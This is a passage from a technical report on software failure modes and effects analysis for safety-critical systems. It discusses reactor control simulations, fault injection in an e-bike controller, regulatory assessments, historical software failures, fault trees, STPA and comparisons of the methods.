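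The method does not account for timing. Snooke argues that the analyst needn't ask when a fault will spread, because sooner or later it can. That is reasonable for identifying possible failures, but it means the method gives the same result for a two-second freeze of `level` as for an eighty-second one.

The tool also can't build a graph from code it can't read. An engineer could represent a sealed module by drawing an arrow from each of its inputs to each of its outputs. This would cover every possible connection between the listed inputs and outputs, but it would cause more false alarms and still miss any stray write the module makes to memory.

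Struss's automated analysis of a truck works without source code because it describes software faults only by the wrong commands they send. The system records whether each quantity is too low, correct or too high, and works out whether a hazard must follow, might follow or can't follow. Somebody still has to describe how wrong inputs affect the commands. For the tank, the method would miss the danger in line 9 unless that person specified that both commands depend on `level`.

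### Simulating the feedwater controller

After finding it hard to predict the feedwater controller's failures by hand, the Brookhaven team ran the control software in its 2009 follow-up. The team translated the valve and pump controllers' software from a proprietary language and combined it with the two processors' source code in one program that passed signals between the parts.

Each run began with the simulated controller in a steady state at full power, using readings recorded at the plant. The tool then changed the variables that represented a failed signal and continued until the outputs settled. Six rules determined whether the plant had lost automatic control. Under one rule, control was lost if both processors had been "tracking" (copying the controllers' outputs instead of calculating their own) for more than a second.

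The team examined sequences of up to three failures, and added a further failure only if the system had survived the earlier ones:

| Failures in sequence | Sequences examined | Sequences that lost automatic control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 421 | 112 | 27% |
| Two | 128,779 | 39,497 | 31% |
| Three | 36,844,679 | 11,972,960 | 32% |

At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 16 years for the pairs and 4,600 years for the triples.

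One pair of failures shows why this analysis would be hard to do on a worksheet. First, the input that indicates to the pump's controller whether the main processor is healthy sticks at "healthy". This has no effect at the time because the main processor is healthy. Later, the main processor loses one of its readings of feedwater flow and hands over to the backup. The valve's controller switches to the backup's commands, but the pump's controller keeps following the main processor, which is now only copying the pump controller's own output back to it, so nothing is controlling the pump.

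An earlier failure sometimes makes a later one harmless. For example, the plant loses automatic control if the main processor receives a false signal that the valve's controller is in manual, but the same signal has no effect if the backup has already taken over.

The plant's own hazard analysis had missed two kinds of scenario. The team found one by hand, the race in which the standby controller takes over before the backup processor can. The simulation revealed the other, which needs only one failure. The valve's controller correctly registers the main processor as healthy, but a fault in its output circuit signals to both processors that the main one has failed. The main processor then starts tracking and the backup starts calculating commands, while the valve's controller continues to use the main processor's signal. The team had expected an ordinary handover. A person could have found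 this scenario without a large search, since it involves a single failure, but would have had to keep track of the main processor's status as recorded in each of three devices.

Simulation therefore handles interdependence between modules well. But the simulations did not show whether detailed SFMEA works, because almost all the failures were in hardware. The team included software faults only as placeholders, so the results mostly show how the existing software responds when something else breaks. The same tool could presumably freeze a variable inside the control program, which would test detailed SFMEA much more directly.

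The simulation had no model of the steam generator, and it could not reproduce how the real controllers lengthen their 50-millisecond cycle when the software takes longer to run.

Closed code is the main obstacle. The NRC observes that a plant's owner should have the source code but that the regulator and its contractors may not. Without it, they could build a simulation from a description of what the software does, though it would be less realistic. The simulation would also repeat any mistake in the description, which might well be wrong about behaviour like the false handover.

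Once the simulation exists, engineers can remove a safeguard and run everything again. The team estimated that the plant would lose automatic control 0.083 times a year, or about once in 12 years. Removing the backup processor raised the estimate to 0.16, while removing the external watchdogs raised it only to 0.092. Watchdogs mainly catch programs that have hung, and the team had chosen the rates of software failure arbitrarily, so the small increase doesn't show that the watchdogs are nearly useless. The NRC warns against using any of these estimates for decisions.

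### Injecting faults into a design model

Engineers can also inject faults into a model of the design before the final code exists. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) did this for the motor controller of an electric bicycle. Their model was in Simulink, a program for building control systems from connected blocks. It included the motor, battery, sensors and air resistance as well as the software. A commercial add-on, Simulink Fault Analyzer, let them freeze, delay, invert, amplify or add noise to a signal whenever a chosen condition was true.

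They began with 15 faults and dropped two that the controller's designer rated as implausible, rare and unimportant. The designer then predicted the effects of the other 13, and the simulation contradicted at least part of the prediction for five of them:

| Injected fault | What the designer expected | What the simulation showed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the sensor for the motor's position | Very high currents; the motor stops | The simulation crashed because one component could not handle an invalid position |
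| Position sensor stuck | The motor slows, stops and stays still | The speed oscillated, and the controller reacted aggressively when the fault cleared |
| Noise on the controller's output | Large swings in current | Slight swings |
| Controller's output amplified | Needless acceleration | Oscillation, then normal behaviour |
| Controller's output stuck | Acceleration until the motor reaches its limit or the fault clears | Speed swung between very high and very low as the fault came and went |

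In the last case the bicycle reached about 40 kilometres an hour, against a legal limit of 25, and then braked sharply without any command from the rider. The designer had foreseen the acceleration but not the braking.

Three of the five surprises came from the five faults in the software controller, and only two from the eight sensor faults. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the view that software failures are harder to predict by reasoning alone. The predictions also came from only one engineer, who was an author of the study. In one of the surprises, the effect was milder than predicted, and the crash exposed a bug in the model of the motor's power supply that the real bicycle might not have. A trained team working through a full worksheet might also have predicted more.

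The method handles timing better than the Brookhaven tool did, because the model includes the physical process. The oscillations came from the controller and the motor reacting to each other, which neither a worksheet nor a graph of the code would show. But the result depends on how long each fault lasts. By default, the add-on removes a fault as soon as its condition stops being true, and Bombarda and colleagues at first overlooked the setting that keeps a sensor fault active after that.

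Common causes were awkward to represent because the add-on could not apply one fault to several signals. To model electrical interference, which can disturb several cables at once, the team had to add a noise source to the model and connect it to every affected signal. Someone has to think of the common cause before they can do this.

Bombarda and colleagues didn't need the final source code, but their findings apply only to the model. If a programmer later adds something like line 9, the simulation will not include it. Generating the code automatically from the model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Snooke and Price point out that a code generator can be correct for normal operation and still produce code that handles failures badly, for instance because it leaves out checks on values. They propose analysing the model first and using the results to direct a second analysis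 of the generated code.

Automation did not make the whole job quick. Bombarda and colleagues estimated that they spent six months learning enough about the motor, the battery and the rest of the system to design realistic faults. Even then, the designer had to correct small mistakes in six of the 13 faults. The work also prompted the designer to think of faults nobody had considered, such as a deteriorating battery.

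### Drafting worksheets with language models

A language model can propose failure modes from a specification, draft rows, or follow a variable through code and explain its path. It doesn't need a formal description of the program's purpose, and it can use manuals and programmers' comments that aren't in a graph. Its value for SFMEA depends on its recall (the share of real failure modes it finds), how many of its rows are wrong, and how long an expert takes to correct them.

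The available evidence comes from related tasks. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, covers several systems that extract failure modes from repair records. Some older text-processing systems achieved a precision above 0.80, meaning that more than four in five of the parts and failure modes they picked out were correct, but precision doesn't measure how many they missed. Another project analysed 1,312 maintenance records for blowout preventers, the devices that seal an oil well in an emergency. It found recurring problems such as damaged seals, but experts had to resolve the ambiguous entries. *From Documents to Database* (2025) also deals with industrial equipment. A new program has no repair records, so success with pumps and seals is weak evidence that these methods would work on software.

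*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) is closer to the question, although it tested systems engineering documents in general rather than FMEA. The researchers gave three language models 52 prompts in each of three configurations, which produced nine sets of documents. They studied the set that was most similar to a human expert's by a statistical measure. On some tasks the model came close to the expert, but even this set contained three recurring kinds of failure, often in combination. A worksheet that reads like an expert's may therefore still need a line-by-line check. Language models have become much better at reading code since early 2025, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

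A company that wants to use a model for SFMEA can test it on its own software. An expert's worksheet makes a poor answer key, because two experts often list different rows and a row that one of them left out may be right. It would be better to plant known faults in a program, along with some harmless changes that look suspicious, and give the same material to the model and to engineers. The tank suggests what to plant:

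- **Interdependence:** a line like line 9, which makes two protections depend on one variable.
- **Timing:** two safeguards whose delays appear in separate documents, so that one takes over before the other.
- **Missing source:** a module with its code removed. A good answer would label any statement about the inside of that module as an assumption.

The company can then count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours of review. Until it has these figures, the safest use of a language model is to suggest failure modes and draft the description of functions that a tracing tool needs. A graph or a simulation, whose results an engineer can reproduce, can still do the tracing.

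### Decisions that remain with people

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure. The Brookhaven team counted any loss of automatic control as a failure, even if an operator could have kept the water at the right level by hand. Under a different rule, many of the 12 million failing triples might have counted as successes. If nobody writes a rule for a particular danger, the tool can miss it millions of times.

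People also have to check the tool. The team compared the tool's results with the manual analysis for all single failures and some pairs and triples, and the NRC wanted systematic verification before anyone used the tool for regulation. Comparing the two analyses can't catch a misunderstanding they share, so it helps to have someone outside the team write or review the rules.

Engineers also have to choose the remedy, but automation makes their choice much less work to test. For the bicycle's noisy speed sensor, the designer suggested a backup that takes over when the noise passes a threshold, and a new simulation showed the bicycle following the desired speed again. The tank's programmers had an equally good reason for adding line 9, but rerunning an automated trace after that change would have warned them before the code reached the factory.

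## Whether a finished analysis is evidence of safety

Designers can use a worksheet to improve a system while they are still working on it. A regulator or customer usually receives the worksheet after the work is done and has to decide whether it is evidence that the system is safe.

In their 2011 study for the NRC and IRSN, Betancourt and colleagues concluded that FMEA makes only a "marginal" contribution to a regulator's assurance about "complex logic". By this they mean software, or programmed hardware, that is too complicated for anyone to ensure by verification alone that it always behaves correctly.

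### Many possible faults, few real ones

Their argument begins with a count. The signal that shuts down a reactor typically depends on more than 50 measurements, and the system converts each measurement into one of at least 100 values. That gives more than

100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

combinations of inputs, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe. For each combination, the program should either shut the reactor down or leave it running. There are therefore at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible programs that are wrong for exactly one combination, and far more that are wrong for several. A computer that checked ten billion combinations a second would need more than 10⁸² years to get through them. If the program also remembers past inputs, the number of possible faults has no limit, because one can always imagine a program that misbehaves one clock tick later.

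A carefully developed safety system contains very few of these faults. Nobody knows which ones, since the developers would have corrected any they knew about. A relay, by contrast, has only a few failure modes and will eventually fail in one of those ways if nobody replaces it.

An analyst has to group the possible faults, and Betancourt and colleagues found problems with grouping them either by cause or by effect. Grouping by cause produces entries such as "missing requirement" or "function that nobody specified". These describe no particular behaviour, so the analyst has nothing to trace, whereas "contacts stuck open" can be followed through a circuit. Grouping by effect produces IRSN's four failure modes, from which the NRC later built its list of nine. These do describe behaviour, but their consequences depend on details of the code and its scheduling that ordinary FMEA tools don't account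 for, so the analyst has to assume the worst every time. The finished worksheet then only repeats what everyone knew beforehand, that a great many possible faults could prevent a shutdown.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems. The tank's valve function should close the valve when the level is above 90 per cent. If it reads the level as a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible readings and 2¹⁰¹ − 1 wrong versions of the function, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Yet two rows cover all of them, one for the valve closing when it should stay open and one for it staying open when it should close. If the function does nothing except command the valve, an engineer who provides a defence against both failures has protected the tank from all these faults without identifying any of them.

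More seriously, both rows would be the same if the function were perfect. A worksheet is evidence that a program is sound only if an unsound program would probably have led to a different worksheet. A functional analysis fails that test because analysts can complete it before the code exists. A detailed analysis does better, since adding line 9 to the tank program adds a row that ends in an overflow. But if the programmer had typed 99 instead of 90 as the level at which the valve closes, an analyst could trace every wrong value of `level_b` through that line and never compare the number with the requirement.

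### Four failures that FMEA supposedly could not have found

Betancourt and colleagues support their argument with four real cases:

| Case | Fault | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce-4 reactor, Canada, January 1990 | Computer stored the wrong return address when it interrupted a routine | A minor fault elsewhere in the plant while the refuelling machine was attached to a fuel channel |
| AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches, United States, January 1990 | Misplaced `break` statement in a program written in C | A specific condition that nobody had known about |
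| Ariane 501, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, June 1996 | Program converted a number into a format that could not hold it | A value above the format's limit |
| Palo Verde Unit 2, United States, discovered May 2005 | Program kept the last good value when it should have tripped the channel | Failure of both redundant input cards in a channel |

They give much the same two reasons each time. The first is that FMEA does not involve analysing the source code, which is wrong about detailed SFMEA, a method they describe in an appendix as an analysis of code. The second is that an analyst cannot pick out this fault from all the other possible ones. That is true, but an analyst can sometimes discover the danger without finding the fault.

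Ariane 501 is the case where SFMEA had the best chance of finding the fault. The rocket lost all its guidance information 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, and then destroyed itself. "Too high" is a standard failure mode for a measured quantity. An analyst who traced a high value through the code, whether it was an error or a correct reading that nobody expected, would have reached the conversion and had to ask what happens when the number does not fit. At the functional level, considering "no output" from the guidance system would have led the analyst to ask whether any backup ran the same program. The official inquiry found that the reviews and tests, though extensive, had not included adequate analysis of the guidance system, so SFMEA might have filled the gap.

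**The AT&T fault** would have been much harder to find. In C, a `switch` statement selects one of several blocks of instructions, and `break` exits the block. A misplaced `break` sometimes made the program run the wrong instructions. A row such as "algorithm gives wrong result" would cover the mistake without revealing it. An analyst might have noticed it while reading the code, but so might someone doing an ordinary code review. The weakness in the network would have been easier to find. An intermittent failure in one New York switching system caused a major outage of the national long-distance service, and "output intermittent" is one of the NRC's nine modes. An analyst who applied that mode to one switching system would have had to ask how the others would respond, though the Brookhaven team's experience suggests that the analyst might have reached the wrong answer.

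At Bruce-4, SFMEA would almost certainly have missed the fault, because the return address was internal to the computer and would not have appeared in a list of the program's variables. But the dangerous event is easy to name: the refuelling machine releases its brake while attached to a fuel channel. Lutz and Woodhouse's worksheet for events includes "wrong timing or order", which leads directly to an entry for this event. An interlock that keeps the brake on regardless of what the computer does would have worked even if nobody knew about the return address.

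Palo Verde is the most troubling case for anyone who has to accept a worksheet, because the result would have depended on which document the analyst used. The system requirements called for a trip when both cards failed. An analyst working from them would have entered "channel trips" as the effect, which would have been reassuring but false. An analyst working from the mistranslated software specification would have had a better chance of finding the problem, because a row that ends with "keeps the last good value" prompts the reader to ask what happens if the reactor then needs to shut down.

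These judgements are informed guesses, but so is the claim that FMEA could not have helped. Betancourt and colleagues do not report that anyone had tried SFMEA on any of the four systems. They also picked faults that other checks had missed, which would make almost any method look weak. For example, AT&T's testers had missed the `break` statement, but few people would conclude from this that testing contributes only marginally to safety.

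### No basis for a requirement

In 2014, the NRC's staff published their own verdict, after reviewing the six methods of Goddard, Bowles and Wan, Lutz and Woodhouse, Hecht, Ozarin, and Snooke. They "did not find a sound technical basis to require" that companies applying for or holding a reactor licence use any of them, and recommended no change to the regulations. They gave several reasons:

- The number of possible faults is large, even in moderately complex software.
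- There is no standard procedure, and no version of the method suits every programming language or system.
- The effects of a fault can depend on timing or on very specific circumstances.
- None of the six methods identifies faults that arise from interactions between systems, or between a system and its surroundings.

The staff also noted that all six were adapted from hardware methods, and that none was developed to give assurance about systems like those in recent reactor applications.

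This verdict is limited. A regulator needs a stronger case to require a method than an engineer needs to try it, because every applicant would have to pay for it. Betancourt and colleagues cite Goddard's estimate that a product whose system-level analysis takes six weeks of labour will probably need six or seven months for the detailed analysis. Without a standard procedure, the NRC also could not easily tell whether an applicant had done the work properly. The staff acknowledged that the methods had been useful to the software's designers.

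The NRC does accept FMEA for hardware, mainly as evidence that no single failure will disable a safety system. Even for hardware, its rules don't prescribe the format or content, and reviewers have to judge whether each analysis is detailed enough. The staff warned that for the new digital systems, FMEA no longer satisfies a related rule, which requires designers to identify the conditions that could degrade a safety system's performance. Some of these conditions are unintended interactions in which no component fails, so an FMEA table has no row for them.

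### What a worksheet can support

Betancourt and colleagues expressly excluded the use of FMEA during development from their conclusion. They found no report of anyone successfully using FMEA to give assurance about software, but acknowledged that several groups had found it useful for discovering safety requirements. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to the functional analysis of the tank, which was worth doing because it led to a second sensor.

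Goddard's defence, that SFMEA is meant to check the architecture and not the code, also applies to the finished system. If he is right, critics who fault a worksheet for missing coding mistakes are judging it by the wrong standard. The worksheet should support the claim that when a given value is wrong, something else keeps the system safe. Regulators have good reason to care about that claim, since nobody can promise that a complex program is free of faults.

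The claim depends partly on the existence of a safe state, which the NRC's staff identified as the important assumption in Goddard's account. A reactor can shut down and the tank's pump can stop, but a rocket 37 seconds into its launch has no safe state to go to.

The other is that the protection does not share the fault. The NRC's *Software-Related Uncertainties in the Assurance of Digital Safety Systems* (2011) describes a dispute about reactor protection systems with four redundant channels that all run identical software. Some in the field argue that a common software failure is not a significant danger, because the developers took defensive measures such as fixing in advance how programs share the computer's resources. The NRC's staff do not think the evidence is sufficient. A worksheet cannot settle this dispute, because an analyst who lists the other three channels as the compensating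 provision for a wrong output has already assumed that they will not fail in the same way.

The NRC's consultants interviewed more than 30 specialists in seven countries for that study. They found that no single approach, such as testing alone or auditing the development process alone, gives adequate assurance. Reviewers should instead expect several kinds of evidence and an explicit argument connecting them to a stated claim. Engineers call this structure an assurance case. SFMEA is therefore not unusual in being insufficient on its own. Haapanen and Helminen similarly concluded, in work for the Finnish nuclear regulator, that FMEA alone cannot provide the evidence needed to approve safety-critical software, so engineers should combine it with other methods.

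For the tank, the claim might be that no single wrong value of `level` can cause an overflow. The worksheet shows that the valve function is the protection that has to work, and the code search and frozen-`level` test described earlier can then confirm that it works. The search and test are much stronger evidence than the worksheet, but without the worksheet, engineers might not have known to do them.

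### The defect that Korean engineers found

The best evidence on whether engineers can find real faults by analysing code in this way concerns a digital reactor protection system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, but the NRC's two publications disagree about which method the engineers used. According to Betancourt and colleagues, the Korean engineers used fault tree analysis to find a defect that had escaped testing and formal verification, which is a mathematical check that a program or its design has the required properties. In a footnote three years later, the NRC's staff credited SFMEA with finding such a defect in a "small, critical software module".

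The Korean engineers' own papers resolve the conflict, because they describe two defects in different programs.

*Fault Tree Analysis of KNICS RPS Software* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2007) describes a module that should shut the reactor down when the margin against overheating the fuel becomes too small. The fault tree showed that one of the module's internal variables would alternate between 0 and 1 when the conditions for a shutdown were met. Formal verification and document reviews had not revealed this. The paper does not report whether testing had also missed it.

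Park, Hur and colleagues (2009), in *Application of Software Safety Analysis Methods*, later applied SFMEA to part of the code for a processor that runs tests on the protection system, using a template of twelve failure modes, four each for a module's function, inputs and outputs. The most significant defect concerned manual tests, for which operators first bypass the channel they want to test. If they bypassed channel D but started a test on channel A by mistake, channel A's processor could send the signal to start the test while that channel was still in service.

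Betancourt and colleagues were therefore right that fault tree analysis found the defect in the shutdown module. The NRC's later footnote seems to combine the two cases. The critical module and the formal verification come from the fault tree case, while the rigorous testing comes from the SFMEA case.

The SFMEA result matters more than one footnote suggests. *Software FMEA Analysis for Safety Software*, which covers the same test processor, confirms that the analysis found further defects in code that had already passed a rigorous system test. This is direct evidence from code, which the Brookhaven study lacked, and it counts against the view that looking for real faults this way is hopeless.

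This evidence is also limited. Park, Hur and colleagues thought the mistaken test unlikely in practice, and the processors that trip the reactor could reject the false signal. The analysis covered only part of one processor's code. The programmers had assembled that code from standard function blocks, which are probably easier to trace than ordinary code. There are no figures for the hours the analysis took.

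Betancourt and colleagues used the Korean work to ask whether an assessor should accept that testing and verification will miss some faults and add another method, or find out why the faults were missed. A reviewer can reasonably ask for both. If SFMEA finds a fault after testing has finished, the same gap in testing may have let others through.

### A reviewer's checklist

A quick check is to take several defects that testers found after the analysis was finished and look in the worksheet for a row that covers each defect's effect. If most of the defects have no such row, the analysts probably considered too few failure modes. The signs below also suggest a weak analysis. A single sign is rarely enough to reject a worksheet, but it is a good reason to ask for more.

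| Warning sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The analysts conclude that the software is free of faults | A narrower claim about how the system handles particular failures |
| The analysts worked from requirements and never returned to the worksheet | Proof that each protection exists in the released code, since at Palo Verde one did not |
| A backup that runs the same program counts as protection | An account of what happens if every copy fails at once |
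| Rows end in "no effect" without a reason | The name of whatever stops the failure, and how anyone would notice if it no longer worked |
| The failure modes include "coding error" or "missing requirement" | The wrong output that would result, because a cause alone cannot be traced |
| Almost every row has the same effect and severity | A full trace for three rows of the reviewer's choice |
| No rows cover testing, maintenance or bypassed equipment | An analysis of those modes, where the Korean engineers found their defect |
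| The analysts dismiss a software failure as improbable | The data behind the estimate |
| Protections have no reaction times | A comparison with the time to hazard |
| Rows about vendor code look as certain as the rest | The basis for each entry: code, document, test or assumption |
| The programmers analysed their own code | A sample of rows that somebody else has worked out independently |
| The analysis led to no changes | A list of the recommendations and what the designers did about each |

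## Fault trees, STPA and combined methods

Even a worksheet with none of those warning signs covers only failures, one at a time. Engineers use fault trees to find dangerous combinations of failures, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangers that can arise while every part works as designed. Some nuclear engineers now combine the two methods, partly because they doubt that SFMEA is enough for digital systems.

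### Software fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and identifies the immediate causes that would be enough to produce it. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them must happen, or with OR if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at "basic events" that need no further breakdown.

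This is a small tree for the twelve-line tank program, with line 9 still in place and the tank filling:

```
Tank overflows
  AND
  ├─ Pump keeps running
  │    OR
  │    ├─ R: pump's power switch sticks on
  │    └─ Program never stops the pump
  │         AND
  │         ├─ L: level sticks at 50
  │         └─ Program never closes the valve (as below)
  └─ Inlet valve stays open
       OR
       ├─ V: valve jams open
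       └─ Program never closes the valve
            OR
            ├─ B: sensor B reads 15 points too low
            └─ L: level sticks at 50 (through line 9)
```

The valve appears in the pump's branch because line 11 stops the pump whenever the program orders the valve closed.

The analyst can now solve the tree with algebra, writing OR as + and AND as ×:

overflow = (R + L × (B + L)) × (V + B + L) = L + R × V + R × B

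The expression shrinks because L × L is just L, and because any combination that includes L adds nothing if L is enough by itself. Each remaining term is a minimal cut set, a group of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. L stands alone, so one stuck value overflows the tank. Without line 9 the result is

overflow = (R + L × B) × (V + B) = L × B + R × V + R × B

and an overflow needs two failures.

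The algebra also covers pairs of failures, which a worksheet normally leaves out. But L is in the valve's branch only because somebody read line 9. An analyst working from the drawing would have produced the second tree and wrongly concluded that no single failure could cause an overflow.

To build the tree from code, the analyst works backward through the statements. The valve stays open if line 10 does not close it, which happens if `level_b` is 90 or less, and only lines 8 and 9 set `level_b`. Korean engineers used a fault tree to find a defect in a reactor shutdown module. Working backward takes less effort than writing a full set of SFMEA rows because the analyst ignores every failure that cannot lead to the top event. However, each unwanted event needs its own tree, and the analyst would not discover from this one that the tank can run dry.

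Chen and colleagues say ordinary fault trees are severely limited in modelling timing, interactions between components and the physical process. In the tank tree, for instance, L has no duration.

### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe control action

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed STPA since 2004. She treats an accident as a loss of control over a process. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe a controller that shuts a reactor down when the pressure passes a limit. Operators expect and accept pressure above that limit during startup. The controller still shuts the reactor down every time, although nothing has failed.

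The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a death or a halt in production, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to which equipment, and what information comes back. Human operators count as controllers.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

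In the third step, analysts check every command against four types of unsafe control action. For the tank's inlet valve, they might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The program does not close the valve while the pump is running and the level is above 90% | Tank overflows |
| Given when not needed | The program closes the valve at a level of 50% | Production stops |
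| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | With the more powerful pump running, the program closes the valve 30 seconds after the level passes 90% | Tank overflows after 20 seconds |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The program stops holding the valve closed while the pump's switch is stuck on | Tank overflows |

Each entry lists the controller, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because closing the valve is right at 95 per cent but wrong at 50.

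These types closely resemble several of the NRC's nine failure modes, so an experienced SFMEA analyst would probably write some of the same entries. The types omit wrong values, such as a pump speed that is too low. Chen and colleagues covered these by extending the fourth type to include "too much" and "too little".

In the last step, analysts look for two kinds of cause. The controller may behave badly, for example because its logic is wrong or its model of the process does not match reality, or it may receive wrong information or none. In the tank, `level_b` is the valve function's model of the liquid, so the analyst would ask what could make it differ from the true level. One cause is line 9, but the analyst will find it only by looking at the code or asking the programmer.

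### HAZCADS and RESHA

STPA lists unsafe commands but doesn't show which combinations defeat a system with several backups. A fault tree shows those combinations, but analysts must supply the software failures that go into it. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, therefore combined the two as Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS).

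Analysts using HAZCADS gather the design data, draw the control structure, list the unsafe commands and build an ordinary fault tree of the equipment. They then add the unsafe commands to the tree as extra events, solve the tree, and sort the cut sets by whether they contain equipment failures, unsafe commands or both.

Williams and Clark tried this on an invented feedwater system, with the loss of both steam generators as the top event. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets and the combined tree had 256, of which 120 mixed equipment failures with unsafe commands and 100 contained only unsafe commands. The ordinary tree left out the digital failures, which makes the increase less impressive. More usefully, eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten.

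The inserted events have no causes beneath them. Williams and Clark call them "undeveloped events" and say that analysts still need to study how each could happen.

Idaho National Laboratory, another government centre, extended the idea to systems with several layers of backups. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, argued that STPA analysts usually leave redundant equipment out of the control structure until the last step, which can hide common cause failures. Their method, redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis (RESHA), has seven steps:

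1. Draw the system in detail, including every duplicate.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures.
3. Draw a control structure for each layer of redundancy, and list the unsafe control actions.
4. Add the relevant actions to the tree.
5. Wherever the same action appears in duplicate components, add an event in which all the duplicates fail together.
6. Solve the tree and look for cut sets with a single event.
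7. Look for the causes of those events and remove them.

The fifth step is the important one. Suppose two identical computers must each close the tank's valve if the other does not. The valve stays open only if both fail, and an ordinary tree shows this as two separate events. With RESHA, the analyst adds the event "both computers fail to close the valve because of the same fault", which becomes a cut set by itself.

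Shorthill and colleagues tested RESHA on a representative reactor shutdown system with four redundant divisions. They found 13 single events that could disable the main protection system. Five were common cause failures of hardware and eight were common cause failures of software. The software failures came from four types of processor or output module, each of which could send the shutdown command late or not at all.

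The 13 depend on the analysts' choices to treat components with the same function as identical and to leave out the other ways to shut the reactor down. When they included the separate automatic system and the operators' controls, every cut set had at least four events. That is reassuring only if the separate system is independent, and Shorthill and colleagues cite earlier evidence that programs written by different teams do not necessarily fail independently.

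### RESHA on the APR1400 display system

Chen and colleagues applied RESHA to the system that warns operators of inadequate core cooling in the APR1400, the Korean reactor design. A display mostly passes on information and gives few commands, so they added a category called the unsafe information flow, in which one component gives another false data. They listed 28 unsafe behaviours:

| Component | Number | Unsafe behaviours of each | Total |
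|---|---|---|---|
| Heater controller | 1 | No power setting; setting too high; setting too low | 3 unsafe control actions |
| Calculators | 5 | No value; value too high; value too low | 15 unsafe information flows |
| Alarms | 5 | Silent when needed; sounds when not needed | 10 unsafe information flows |

The most interesting result is that if the heater controller sets the wrong power, four of the five calculators and their alarms are wrong together. Some of the reactor's sensors contain a small heater, and the system works out conditions in the core from how hot these sensors get. The wrong power therefore makes healthy sensors give misleading readings. Design reviewers should know about this dependency, which resembles the one that `level` creates in the tank.

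The larger counts are less informative. Chen and colleagues reported 28 common cause failures across the whole display system, which has two redundant divisions. They assumed that the divisions are identical, so each of the 28 unsafe behaviours automatically counts as a failure of both. If the divisions ran different software, most or all of the 28 would need a new justification.

The analysts also reported 15 common cause failures within a division, and 43 single-event software cut sets, each supposedly enough to make an operator fail to shut down a reactor when necessary. The total of 43 equals 28 plus 15, which suggests that they counted both groups. But a failure confined to one division should leave the other working, and they do not explain why it would be enough.

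Some of the 43 also seem to belong under a top event other than failure to shut down. In the example that Chen and colleagues work through, the heater power is too low, the alarms sound and the operator shuts down a healthy reactor, which costs money.

Finally, the tree leaves out three other sources of information. The designers were relying on two of them as backups, one running on a different type of computer platform and the other entirely analogue. If the tree included them, a single software fault in the display system would probably not be enough to cause the top event, as in the reactor shutdown study. Chen and colleagues still recommend making the two divisions different, because operators look at this display first. That advice is sensible, but it follows from the decision to treat the divisions as identical and does not depend on the counts.

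### Comparisons of the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran the only controlled experiment among these comparisons. In late 2014 they randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group had two hours of training and two hours of work for each task, and wrote a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

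| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two. The students rated all three methods about equally easy to use.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of correct requirements, so they could not measure recall in the usual sense, as the share of correct answers found. They instead divided each method's requirements by the total from all three. The three averages add up to exactly one, which implies that the total counted a requirement more than once if more than one method produced it. The score is therefore closer to each method's share of everything the students wrote down. Some of STPA's lead also came from extra time, as it was only about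 10 per cent ahead of FMEA per minute. Each method's average is based on only three group reports by beginners. The study is modest evidence that STPA helps beginners think of more requirements, but it provides no evidence about code.

In the other direct comparison, experienced people got nearly equal results with the two methods. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. One author had already used STPA on it. Another, with 20 years in industry, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

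FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched hazards from STPA, and only FMEA found the other eight. The study's matching table lists 11 hazards that only STPA found, but its diagram shows nine. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA and FMEA revealed almost the same number of software hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages, while FMEA ranked the hazards by risk, which STPA does not do. Only one analyst used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst. Still, a team that used both methods would have found 30 hazards instead of 21 or 22, which is a good argument for using both on a system where a missed hazard could kill someone.

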